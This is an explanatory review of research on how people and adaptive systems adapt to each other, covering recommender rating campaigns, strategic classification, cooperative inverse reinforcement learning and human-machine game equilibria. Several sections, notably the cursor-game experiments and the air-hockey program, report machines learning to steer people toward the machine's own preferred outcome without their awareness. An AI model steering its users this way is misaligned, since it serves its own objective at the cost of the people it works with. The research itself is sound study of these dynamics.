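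Now suppose 50 of the 100 mainstream readers also rate the niche book, though they don't care for it. If they rate it 0.8, the second pattern reaches a strength of 4.9 and still disappears. At 0.9 it reaches 5.3, and the nine readers get the book they want. If the 50 rated it above 1, the recommender would start offering it to them as well. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a campaign with ratings in such a middle range will improve recommendations, and they give a method for finding a suitable rating when those conditions can be met. The campaign also works only if some mainstream readers stay out of it. If all 100 rated the book 0.9, it would look like one more popular book, the pattern that distinguishes the nine readers would become weaker than before, and the nine would get popular books again.

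The researchers also simulated campaigns with data from Goodreads, a website where readers record and rate books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it on altered data in which 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked the biggest hits had added niche books to their shelves. Recommendations improved considerably for the niche readers the campaign was meant to help, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But a real campaign would struggle to recruit such a large share of readers.

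Participants often see such campaigns as protests, but in this model the campaigns also help the platform, which serves more people well and records more activity as a result. A group that wanted to bury an author or promote a fraud could use the same method to distort the same patterns, and no one could tell from the ratings alone which kind of campaign had produced them.

### When hiding pays

The users described so far wanted the system to serve them well, and they gave false signals because it would have misread or overreacted to true ones. A person has a stronger reason to hide something if the system will use it against them. Economists call a well-known case of this the *ratchet effect*. The name comes from planned economies, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year and so had a reason to produce less than it could.

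Pricing works the same way. Suppose a subscription is worth $10 a month to you, and the seller knows only that it is worth either $10 or $6 to each customer. This month's price is $9. If you buy, you gain $1, but the seller learns that you are a high-value customer and charges you $10 next month, so you gain nothing then. If you refuse, the seller assumes you are a low-value customer and charges you $6 next month, so you gain $4. Refusing is better for you if you value a dollar next month more than a quarter as much as a dollar now.

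In general, hiding pays when

value − price now < δ × (value − price after hiding)

where δ is the weight you give to the future, and buying now would cost you all your later gains. A seller who understands this can't treat a refusal as proof of a low value. If next month matters to you as much as this one, you will not buy until this month's price falls to $6. But at $6 the low-value customers buy too, so your purchase does not tell the seller which kind of customer you are.

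As the buyer, your problem is that you can't trust the seller to ignore what you did this month. If the seller could make a binding promise to charge $9 next month whatever happened, you would buy in both months and gain $2. In the model by Haupt and colleagues, a promise to ignore what someone watches solves a similar problem. Such promises work only if people believe them, and users of a pricing algorithm usually have no way to check whether a promise is being kept.

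This suggests, as a rough test, that people will conceal things only when the system recognizes them later, is free to act on what it has learned, and they expect to lose as a result. A shopping assistant that works for a store may meet all three conditions. When an assistant shares its user's goal, the last condition fails, and the user has reason to reveal more than usual or even to teach the assistant.

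### Seeking a favorable decision

Much of the research on how people adapt to algorithms concerns loans, jobs and college places, where applicants want a "yes" whether or not they deserve it. In what researchers call *strategic classification*, applicants know something about the decision rule and change their features, the facts the rule uses, before the decision. People who described themselves as more analytical when an AI assessed them were doing this.

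Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with a credit score of at least 600, and anyone can raise their score by 20 points through a trick that does nothing for their ability to repay. People with a true score of 580 will use the trick to qualify. If the bank responds by raising the cutoff to 620, it accepts the right people again, but someone with a true score of 605 now has to use the trick to get the loan they deserve. Like the minority users, they have to exaggerate because other people do.

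Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, because the bank's rule changes the data the bank receives. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that most models of strategic behavior specify what people are trying to achieve, whereas performative prediction assumes only that their data change smoothly with the model. That assumption can be enough to work out where retraining will settle, but interpreting a particular skip or application also requires knowing what the person wanted.

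Cen and colleagues point out in the music player study that listeners usually want the recommender to learn their tastes accurately, unlike the loan applicants in the original version of strategic classification. Later versions also cover people who want a correct decision, but those versions usually involve a single decision, whereas a listener expects every action to affect many future recommendations.

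A bank can reasonably give less weight to features that are easy to fake, because faking them helps the applicant at the bank's expense. But a music app that treated skips and searches as attempts to manipulate it would be discarding its listeners' corrections. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry's horror fan gave the platform false data about comedies, but the platform would have recommended worse films without that data.

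## How should an assistant read the acts of someone who is teaching it?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in an assistance game, or CIRL, a person who teaches the assistant can get more from it than one who acts as if it weren't there. How the assistant should respond is less clear. If it treats every act as a lesson, it learns faster from people who are teaching, but it draws false conclusions from people who are just doing the task.

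### The formal game

A CIRL game has six parts, written ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P_0, γ⟩. S is the set of possible states of the world, and A_H and A_R are the sets of acts the human and the robot can take. T gives the probability of each next state after both have acted. Θ is the set of possible goals, and R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward for acts a_H and a_R in state s when the goal is θ. P_0 gives the probability of each starting state and goal. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.

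Both players know P_0 and see each other's acts, but only the human sees θ. The game has no separate reward for teaching or learning, so teaching is worthwhile only when it raises their shared reward.

A solution is a pair of policies that earns the highest expected total reward. Each policy could depend on everything that has happened so far, which makes the best pair extremely hard to find when two players know different things. CIRL is easier because the goal is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair in which the robot's policy depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, meaning the probability it gives to each goal. The human's policy depends on these and the goal itself.

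The human's best action therefore depends on what the robot believes. Someone who wants coffee should act differently in front of a robot that already knows this than in front of one that expects tea, even if the kitchen looks the same. An assistant that assumes people respond only to the kitchen and the goal will miss this difference.

### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's main example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends. At the start, the robot treats every value of θ as equally likely.

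Suppose θ, the value of one paperclip, is 0.52. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes she is acting as she would alone concludes only that θ is between 0.5 and 1. It can learn nothing more, so its best policy is to act on the average, 0.75. At that value, 90 paperclips are worth 67.5 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot makes the paperclips. At the true value they are worth 46.8, and adding the human's two brings the total to 47.84.

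If she makes one of each instead, she earns 1. The robot then infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 for any θ, so the total is 51. She loses 0.04 on her own turn but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

The same sums show when this pays:

Two paperclips: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ

Two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)

One of each: 1 + 50 = 51

Making one of each is best when neither 92θ nor 92(1 − θ) exceeds 51, so θ must be between 41/92 and 51/92. This is about 0.446 to 0.554, the range the paper gives. A literal human would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

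Once the robot knows that she is choosing this way, it has no reason to change its replies, so each policy is a best response to the other. If she chooses one of each, θ now averages 0.5, and the mixed batch is still best. If she chooses two paperclips, θ averages about 0.78, and 90 paperclips are still best.

Averaged over all possible preferences, teaching raises the total in this game only from 69 to about 69.3. It changes the human's choice for about 11 percent of those preferences, and the benefit goes entirely to people with nearly balanced preferences, whom the robot would otherwise misjudge. Teaching also works when the robot doesn't know that the human is teaching. A literal robot that sees one of each infers that θ is exactly 0.5, which is slightly wrong but leads it to make the right batch. The horror fan's false signals led to better films in a similar way.

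Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid, and then the robot has to find its own way from a random starting point. In one example, a literal human went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching human visited both of the good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did significantly better after teaching, even though it interpreted every path literally. It learned most when it assumed people were moderately rational. If it assumed they were almost perfectly rational, many different goals would have led to the same path, so the teacher couldn't show the robot which one was right.

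The researchers therefore expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly, even if other demonstrations would earn more reward. Designers who assume that people demonstrate whatever earns the most reward would then be wrong about the most experienced users.

### A robot that expects to be taught

The robot can adjust to the human too, by treating an act as something the human chose partly to inform it. Researchers call such a robot *pragmatic*, a term from the study of how listeners work out what speakers mean beyond their literal words.

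This creates a circle. The best act depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on what the human would have done with each possible goal. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for policies that fit together, which they call a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium:

P(act | goal, belief) ∝ exp(β × Q)

new belief in goal ∝ P(act | goal, belief) × old belief in goal

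Q is the total the team can expect after the act, given the goal and the robot's belief. The first line is the Boltzmann model again, except that the value of an act now includes its effect on the robot. The second line is Bayes' rule. Because Q depends on the new belief and the new belief depends on Q, both lines have to hold at once. Fisac and colleagues solve them by working backward from the end of the task.

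In one simulation, the human wants soup but the robot expects salad. When she waits on the second turn, the pragmatic robot takes the pause as a sign of soup, because a teacher who wanted salad would have added spinach. They finish the right meal. A literal robot that sees the same acts fails to work out what she wants. With four recipes and β at 5, a teaching human and a pragmatic robot cooked the right one 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for a literal human and robot. With β at 1, the human acts so randomly that both pairs usually fail.

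*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) found that waiting could be a signal in another simulated kitchen. The human wants either a sandwich, made of bread and meat, or a soup that also needs tomatoes. If she is literal, she is equally likely to start with bread or meat for a sandwich, and with any of the three ingredients for soup. A robot that begins undecided and sees her prepare bread can be only 60 percent sure that she wants a sandwich. In the optimal solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste time if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because it knows she would have prepared tomatoes for soup.

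Adding bread could carry the same message if both sides understood it that way. Fisac and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a human presses a red or blue button to ask for a red or blue object. Matching the colors seems natural, though swapping them would work just as well if both players expected it. So a person and a robot who meet for the first time may not settle on the same pair of policies, even if a pair fits together perfectly.

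Malik and colleagues also made these games much faster to solve. The earlier method considered every rule the human might use to choose an act for each recipe, and with four acts and four recipes there are 4⁴ = 256 rules. Their method calculates her best act for each recipe directly, which is possible because she knows the goal. On a problem with three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to about a tenth of a second.

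They could then test mismatched pairs. This table gives the percentage of simulated four-recipe games in which each pair made the right meal. "Noisy" humans follow the Boltzmann model, and the others always choose the act with the highest value.

| Simulated human | Robot expects a teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a literal human | Robot expects a noisy literal human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
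| Teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Noisy teacher | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Literal | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Noisy literal | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

The human's behavior matters far more here than the robot's expectations. A robot that expects a literal human does as well with a teacher as robots that expect teaching, provided it doesn't also expect the human to be noisy. Much of the gap between 97 and 46 percent in the study by Fisac and colleagues may therefore have come from the human's teaching rather than the robot's interpretation.

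Malik and colleagues tested the two kinds of robot with 12 people, each of whom cooked four meals with each robot. The pragmatic robot's average advantage across all the meals was not statistically significant (p = .08). It did clearly better when there were five possible recipes, but each person played that version only once per robot. Ten of the 12 people preferred the pragmatic robot. However, the researchers had told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that did not, so the labels could have influenced both how people rated the robots and how they played. Many people said they behaved similarly with both robots, and one said she always tried to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as she could.

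### Which mistake is worse?

Designers often can't tell whether a particular person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it does more damage to mistake a literal person, who isn't trying to teach, for a teacher, or to mistake a teacher for a literal person. In their example, a robot watches someone cross a park and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. If it isn't, both take the pavement.

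Suppose the robot starts undecided and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed from a half to a third. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was literal, the pragmatic robot may be wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

To compare the costs, suppose that a robot's shortcut across the grass is worth 3 points if grass is allowed and costs 1 point if it isn't, while going around is worth nothing. At a probability of one-third, the shortcut is still worth taking, so the literal robot always crosses. The pragmatic robot crosses only if the person did. The average scores are:

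| | Person is teaching | Person is literal |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the same order holds in every game with a shared payoff, apart from possible ties. Write U(human, robot) for the payoff, H0 for a literal human, H1 for a teaching one, R0 for a literal robot and R1 for a pragmatic one. Then:

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

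The proof takes three steps:

1. R1 is the best response to H1, so no other robot does better with a teacher.
2. H1 is the human's attempt to improve on H0 with a literal robot, so the switch from H0 to H1 can't lower the payoff.
3. R0 is the best response to H0, so no other robot does better with a literal human.

This works even if the human teaches imperfectly, as long as her teaching does at least as well with the literal robot as acting literally would.

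The literal robot's two scores always lie between the pragmatic robot's two, so it is the safer choice for a designer who fears the worst case. The pragmatic robot can still score higher on average, and in the park it does if more than a third of people are teaching. A designer can't tell from the ranking how many people teach, or how large the gains and losses are in a particular task.

### What people did on a colored grid

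Milli and Dragan tested the ranking with data from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), in which people either performed a task or demonstrated it. Ho and colleagues start from the idea that a good teacher picks examples that rule out the alternatives. For example, 2, 18 and 202 teach "even numbers" better than 2, 2 and 2, although both sets fit the rule.

Sixty people moved around a grid of colored tiles toward a goal worth 10 points, and two were excluded for missing data. White tiles were safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose 2 points per step, which gives eight possible rules. Every participant knew which colors were safe. Half just did the task. The other half also knew that another person would watch their path and use it to play on a different grid, and that the points this person earned would be added to the participant's bonus.

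People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. The demonstrators wandered over several safe colors and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. This makes sense as teaching, because someone who repeatedly steps on orange is very unlikely to be losing points there. Safe tiles carried no penalty, so the two groups won similar rewards. A standard program for inferring rewards, which assumed that everyone was just doing the task, learned the rules better from the demonstrators.

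Milli and Dragan gave these paths to a literal robot and a pragmatic one, and counted how often each guessed the right rule. As their proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. With people who were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one, but that difference was not statistically significant. The safe reading is that expecting to be taught brought no detectable benefit, even when people had been told to teach.

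The proof rules this out for people who follow the model, so the participants must have behaved differently. Some of them may not really have been teaching. When Milli and Dragan fitted both models to each person, the teaching model was the better fit for only 70 percent of the demonstrators, while the literal model was the better fit for 90 percent of the other group. In simulations where only 70 percent of the demonstrators taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, and the literal robot's hardly changed.

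This explains only part of the result, because even at 90 percent the pragmatic robot would still have done better than the literal one. People must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways, not yet identified, that hurt the pragmatic robot more. A pragmatic robot relies on more detailed assumptions about how people teach, so more of its assumptions can be wrong.

The test also put the pragmatic robot at a disadvantage. Participants thought they were teaching a person and never saw how the learner interpreted their paths, so unlike someone who uses an assistant every day, they couldn't correct a misunderstanding or learn which signals worked.

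### A better forecast can give a worse guess

To see whether a more accurate model of people would help the pragmatic robot, Milli and Dragan gave it one in which each act is partly literal and partly teaching. The new model predicted the demonstrators' paths far better, but the robot guessed the rules no better than before.

They explain how this can happen with a small example, which is easier to follow with drinks. A person wants tea or coffee, and the robot sees them pick up a teapot, a mug or a coffee grinder. Of three people who wanted tea, two picked up the teapot and one a mug. Of six who wanted coffee, two picked up a mug and four the grinder. Here are two models of these people:

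| Model | Tea: teapot | Tea: mug | Coffee: mug | Coffee: grinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly, and it makes the nine acts four times as probable as model B does. Now the robot has to guess the drink, starting from even odds. The teapot and the grinder settle the matter under both models, so only the mug is in doubt. Under model A, it leaves tea and coffee equally likely. Under model B, coffee is twice as likely, and two of the three mugs did belong to coffee drinkers. Model B gives the three correct answers a joint probability of 4/27, compared with 1/8 for model A. (The paper prints a smaller figure for model B, which must be a slip, because it would reverse the result.)

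Model B does better only because two errors cancel. The robot started from even odds although coffee was twice as popular, and model B overestimates how often coffee drinkers pick up mugs. With the right starting odds, model A would give the better guesses too. Wrong starting odds are unlikely to be the problem on the colored grid, where people demonstrated all eight rules.

More generally, a model can predict people's acts well and still guess their goals badly. Capturing habits that are the same whatever the goal improves its predictions, but it doesn't help infer the goal, because Bayes' rule depends only on how much more likely an act is under one goal than under another. A model could describe perfectly how often people pause or double back and still be wrong about the few acts that separate orange from purple. Designers who want good guesses should therefore test those guesses on people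 whose goals they already know.

### When nothing the person does can help

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pragmatic robot on different grounds, arguing that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes. They have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

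A human who wants the first shape has to place her block at the side. A literal human who wants the second shape would do the same half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the first shape is b, a literal robot that sees a block at the side raises it to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

The researchers call this a ceiling because assuming that the human is more rational can't raise the robot's belief any further. If b is below one-third, the result is below one-half, so the robot responds to a block at the side by putting its own on top. If the human puts her block on top, the robot puts its own at the side. Either way they build the second shape, so a person who wants the first can't get it. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have built upward to signal this, so it takes a block at the side as proof of the first shape, however unlikely that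 shape seemed before.

The literal robot can still be right more often than the pragmatic one. Suppose one person in five wants the first shape. The literal robot always builds the second, so it satisfies 80 percent of people whether or not they are teaching. The pragmatic robot satisfies everyone if they all teach, but only 60 percent if nobody does, because half of those who want the second shape happen to place their block at the side.

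But the people it fails can start with a block on top next time, while those the literal robot fails have no remedy unless its starting guess changes. For an assistant that one person uses repeatedly, being able to adjust may matter more than a better score with strangers. In a longer task, the literal robot would get more evidence and the ceiling would matter less.

The proof covers only games in which the human has a distinct signal for every goal and loses nothing by signaling. The paperclips and staples game doesn't qualify, because three acts can't distinguish every preference and making one of each gives the human slightly less of what they want. The study also had no human participants. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), a review, still treats mutual teaching between people and AI agents as a research agenda, and warns that simulated partners can't replace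 evidence about how people learn.

Another possibility is that the pragmatic robots in these tests stop reasoning too soon. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares a teacher and learner who adjust to each other only once with a pair who keep adjusting until their policies stop changing. When the researchers altered one side's assumptions about which evidence fits which conclusion, communication suffered more in the pair that had adjusted once. This suggests that a robot could be more robust if it reasoned further about the person. But both sides in these simulations were trying to communicate, so the result doesn't address Milli and Dragan's main worry, which is that the person may not be teaching at all.

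Current language models tend to interpret instructions pragmatically without special training. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested how they handle instructions that leave something out. With a speaker who relied on context to supply the missing details, a GPT model chose the interpretation suggested by context 98 percent of the time, Claude 92.4 percent and Gemini 88.8 percent. With a more literal speaker, for whom such guesses were often wrong, the rate fell to 79 percent for GPT and 70 percent for Gemini but stayed at 92.4 percent for Claude. The models did report less certainty about the literal speaker's incomplete instructions. Some people also kept following the context with less confidence, while others began to vary their guesses.

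An assistant that fills a gap in an instruction runs a similar risk to one that treats an act as a lesson. If it always assumes people chose their words to inform it, it will find hints that a literal speaker never meant to give. If repeated wrong guesses make it less certain, that doubt can at least prompt it to ask.

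## Where do a person and a machine end up when each adapts to the other?

In an assistance game, the human and the robot have the same goal, so each gains when the other adapts well. Many real machines serve goals that differ somewhat from their users'. A store may design its shopping assistant to increase sales, and the controller of a motorized leg brace may balance the wearer's effort against battery life. When such a machine and its user adapt to each other, their behavior may settle at a point that is not the best one for either's goal. Game theory can predict where that point lies, and experiments show that it depends on how fast the machine adapts and on what it adjusts.

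### Who leads and who sets the rules

At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own action, though both may still do badly. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling contest into tasks that people played by moving their hands. Pairs of people mostly ended up at Nash equilibria, while individuals who played both sides, using both hands, found cooperative solutions.

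At a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player leads and the other follows. The leader chooses an action, taking into account that the follower will respond with whatever is best for the follower.

At a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits to a rule for responding to whatever the follower does. For example, a salesperson decides freely how hard to work, but the employer sets a commission rate that makes the amount of work the employer wants the salesperson's best choice.

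### A game with a cursor and a bar

In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) designed a game simple enough to work out all these outcomes in advance. Chasnov and colleagues published a later version in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

The participant moves a cursor left or right, which sets a number h between −1 and 1. A bar on the screen shows the participant's cost, and the participant's task is to keep the bar as small as possible. The machine observes h and chooses a number m, which also affects the bar but never appears on the screen. The machine has a cost of its own:

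Person's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

Machine's cost = m²/2 − hm + h²

The researchers chose these formulas to keep the possible outcomes far enough apart to distinguish. The positions in this table come from their work, and the costs follow from the formulas.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's ideal | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
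| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly predicts the other's reactions | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leads (machine's ideal) | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

To find the machine's best reply to a given h, set the slope of its cost with respect to m to zero:

m − h = 0, so m = h

The machine does best by copying the person. The same step gives the person's best reply to a machine that stays still:

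h − m/3 + 2/15 = 0, so h = m/3 − 2/15

At the Nash equilibrium both equations hold, which gives h = m = −0.2. But a person whose every move the machine copies faces a different problem. Putting m = h into the person's cost gives

2h²/5 − 4h/25 + 12/125

When the machine responds optimally to the person, the person's cost is lowest at h = 0.2, the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person leading. The person's cost is much lower there than at the Nash equilibrium, and the machine's cost is the same at both.

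### How speed decides who leads

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting m in the direction that lowered its own cost. In this game, each step moves m a fraction α of the way toward h. At 60 steps a second, a machine with α at 0.003 takes almost four seconds to close half the gap, while one with α at 1 copies the person immediately. Twenty people each played 14 rounds of 40 seconds, two at each of seven values of α.

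As the machine got faster, people's choices shifted from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the person leads. They could have made this shift without planning, just by watching the bar as they moved the cursor. Suppose both players are at −0.2 and the person tries −0.1. If the machine stays where it is, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, so the person moves back. If the machine follows at once, the cost falls to 0.116, so the person keeps going.

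At the slowest speed, however, α was zero, so the machine didn't adapt. Its choice was fixed at −0.2, and this condition shows only that people can find the best reply to a constant. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence about machines that adapt slowly. It tested versions of the game in which the person, the machine or both chose two numbers at once, with 30 people in each version. When both chose two numbers, people's typical choices were near the Nash equilibrium with α at 0.001, near the Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.1, and about halfway between the two at 0.01.

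Isa and colleagues showed another 30 people a grid of shaded dots around the cursor, which indicated what the cost would be at nearby positions if the machine stayed where it was. These people generally made choices closer to the Nash equilibrium than people who saw only their current cost did. But with a fast machine, a promising dot could turn darker as soon as the person moved toward it. A display that explains a system to its user can therefore mislead if it leaves out how the system will react.

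### A machine that measures people's reactions

The second experiment had 20 new participants and a machine that chose m = Lh, where h was the person's choice. The machine began by copying the person (L = 1) and then adjusted the slope L. Rounds came in pairs, and in one round of each pair the machine added a small constant to m. It compared the two rounds to measure how the person's choice changed when the machine's did. It then switched to the rule that would be best if the person kept reacting the same way.

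But the new rule changed how the person reacted. In theory, a person facing a copying machine lowers h by 0.2 for each unit that m rises. The machine's best response is a slope of about 1.17. Under that steeper rule, the person reacts more strongly, so the machine makes its rule steeper again. The process settles when the machine's slope is about 1.35 and the person lowers h by 0.54 per unit. Economists call this a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*, because each side is right about how the other reacts and does the best it can given those reactions.

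By the tenth pair of rounds, the measured slopes did not differ significantly from these predictions. People's choices of h had moved about two-thirds of the way from the Stackelberg equilibrium to the predicted point.

At the predicted point, the person's cost is lower than at the start, while the machine's has more than doubled. Learning about the person leaves the machine worse off because it makes the fixed-human assumption in every round, treating each reaction it measures as permanent. A recommender that keeps retraining on its users' latest clicks can settle on a poor model for a similar reason.

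The direction of a person's reaction depends on the machine. If someone raises m by one unit, the person's best reply is to raise h by a third when the machine ignores the person, but to lower h when the machine copies the person. A designer who relied on data from the first case would wrongly expect the person to raise h in the second, even though the person's objective is the same in both.

### A machine that learns to steer

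The third machine also followed a rule of the form m = Lh and began by copying. In each pair of rounds, it tried two slightly different slopes, compared its own costs after the person had adapted to each, and moved toward the one that gave the lower cost. This didn't require any information about the person's cost.

The machine's ideal outcome is h = m = 0. To get there, it needs a rule that makes zero the person's best choice. Very close to zero, only two terms in the person's cost matter. Raising h by a small amount adds 2/15 of that amount to the cost. It also raises m by L times the amount, which takes off 22/75 of the rise in m. The two effects cancel when

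2/15 = 22L/75, so L = 5/11, or about 0.45

Under this rule, people can still put the cursor wherever they like, but any move away from zero makes the bar grow.

People's choices moved toward zero over ten pairs of rounds. Chasnov and colleagues report that the final choices did not differ significantly from the machine's ideal (p = .07), although the slope of the machine's rule still did. The first result is weak evidence that people reached the ideal. The average choice was still about 0.7 standard deviations from the target, and the reported test statistic of 2.1 matches that p-value only if the test used about 10 observations, not 20. With 20, the difference would have been borderline significant. The steering is still hard to doubt, because it also appeared when the researchers started the machine from a different rule, gave it nine different targets, or used cost formulas of another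 shape.

People's predicted cost at the machine's ideal is 0.096. This is worse than leading a fast copier but better than the Nash equilibrium, so the steered person still does better than one whose partner stays fixed at −0.2. With other formulas, the steered person's cost could be much higher.

In all three experiments, participants adapted while seeing only the bar, not what the machine did. They didn't need to know that anything was reacting to them. The researchers asked how demanding the task was, but not what participants believed about it, so some may have suspected a hidden partner. Still, the experiments are good evidence that people can adapt to a machine, and end up where it steers them, without being aware of its actions. In the studies of music listeners and job applicants, by contrast, people changed their behavior because of what they believed about a system.

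Someone who understood the machine's method could try to manipulate the machine in turn, for example by accepting a taller bar for a few rounds to teach it that a certain rule doesn't work. Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning would reduce the machine's advantage, though the machine could then reason one step further, and so on without end. They didn't observe this in practice.

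### The same method in the person's service

A machine can also find what is best for the person by trying out rules and watching how the person responds. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), the person and the machine share one cost, but only the person can see it, as the size of a circle. This is close to an assistance game, except that the machine doesn't try to work out the cost and looks only for the pair of actions that makes it smallest.

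Suppose the best value for both the person's action, h, and the machine's action, m, is zero, but the machine estimates that the best m is 0.4. The machine first holds m at 0.4, and the person settles on h = 0. The machine then sets m = h + 0.4, so the person can bring m closer to zero by lowering h, but doing so moves h away from zero. Under the study's formula, h²/2 + m²/2, the best compromise is h = −0.2, which makes m = 0.2. The machine takes 0.2 as its next estimate and repeats the process, halving the error each time.

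Eighty people played this version, ten from each of eight starting points. The machine's estimates moved rapidly toward the best values and closely matched simulations of people who always gave the best response. Three harder versions, with 20 people each, also worked. However, the researchers had told everyone what to minimize, and the formula was simple. An exoskeleton would have to find settings that suit its wearer when nobody knows exactly what the wearer is trying to minimize.

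Other machines do estimate the person's cost function as they go. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes one such robot, which 20 people used for several two-minute trials. For a representative participant, the estimates settled in about 20 seconds, at what the researchers call an apparent Nash equilibrium. The cursor game suggests that a stable estimate may still describe only how a person behaves with that particular robot.

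### When should a robot insist?

None of the machines described so far modeled how a person's behavior changes from one moment to the next. A robot that does can decide whether to adapt or wait for the person to adapt. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) presents such a robot for tasks such as carrying a table out of a room. One way of turning the table works better, but the person may start turning it the other way.

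In the model, people respond only to the last few moves. This assumption, the "bounded memory" of the title, keeps the number of situations the robot must consider manageable. Each person in the model also has a level of adaptability, which is how likely they are to switch to the robot's way after a disagreement. The robot can't observe this level, so it estimates it from what the person does when the two disagree.

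Suppose the better way is worth 4 points more, and every clash loses 1 point. Half of people give way after 80 percent of clashes, and the other half never do. At first, the expected gain from a clash is 0.5 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.6 points, so the robot should insist. If the person doesn't give way, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that they are adaptable from one-half to one-sixth. The expected gain from another clash is now only about 0.5 points, less than the point it would lose, so the robot should do it the person's way. A robot that assumed everyone was adaptable would keep insisting with people who never give way.

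Kumar and colleagues report that the table-carrying study had 69 participants. People rated the robot as more trustworthy when it used this model to account for their adaptability than when it ignored their adaptability and followed the best strategy, though the difference was only just significant (p = .048). They rated its performance and trustworthiness about the same as those of an established method for training people and robots together. Nikolaidis and colleagues say the robot still influences people who adapt by guiding them, but stops when they resist.

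People may also resist because they misjudge what the robot can do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* treats people as starting with a wrong idea of the robot's abilities and correcting it as they watch. In one task, the robot deliberately fails early on, for instance by trying to lift a bottle that is too heavy. This takes extra time, but the person learns which objects to handle themselves. The robot gives up some reward to inform the person, just as the human may do for the robot in an assistance game.

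### Learning a partner's hidden strategy

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that learns its own description of its partner, so a designer doesn't have to decide in advance what adaptability means and how it affects behavior. The program condenses the last round of interaction into a few numbers, and learns to choose numbers that help it predict what will happen in the next round. The numbers are *latent*, meaning they represent something the program can't observe directly, in this case the partner's current strategy and how it is changing.

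Xie and colleagues trained their program to maximize reward over repeated interactions, so it learned to influence its partners as well as to predict them. One of their tests was air hockey. If an opponent always aims away from where the robot blocked the last shot, the robot can learn this pattern and be ready for the next shot. If it also plans over many rounds, it can choose where to block now so that the next shot is easier to stop.

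The partners in most of these tests were programs with regular habits. A person may change strategy for reasons unrelated to the last round, or may notice the pattern and break it. Some researchers therefore train AI partners for cooperative games by pairing them with simulated people who are also learning.

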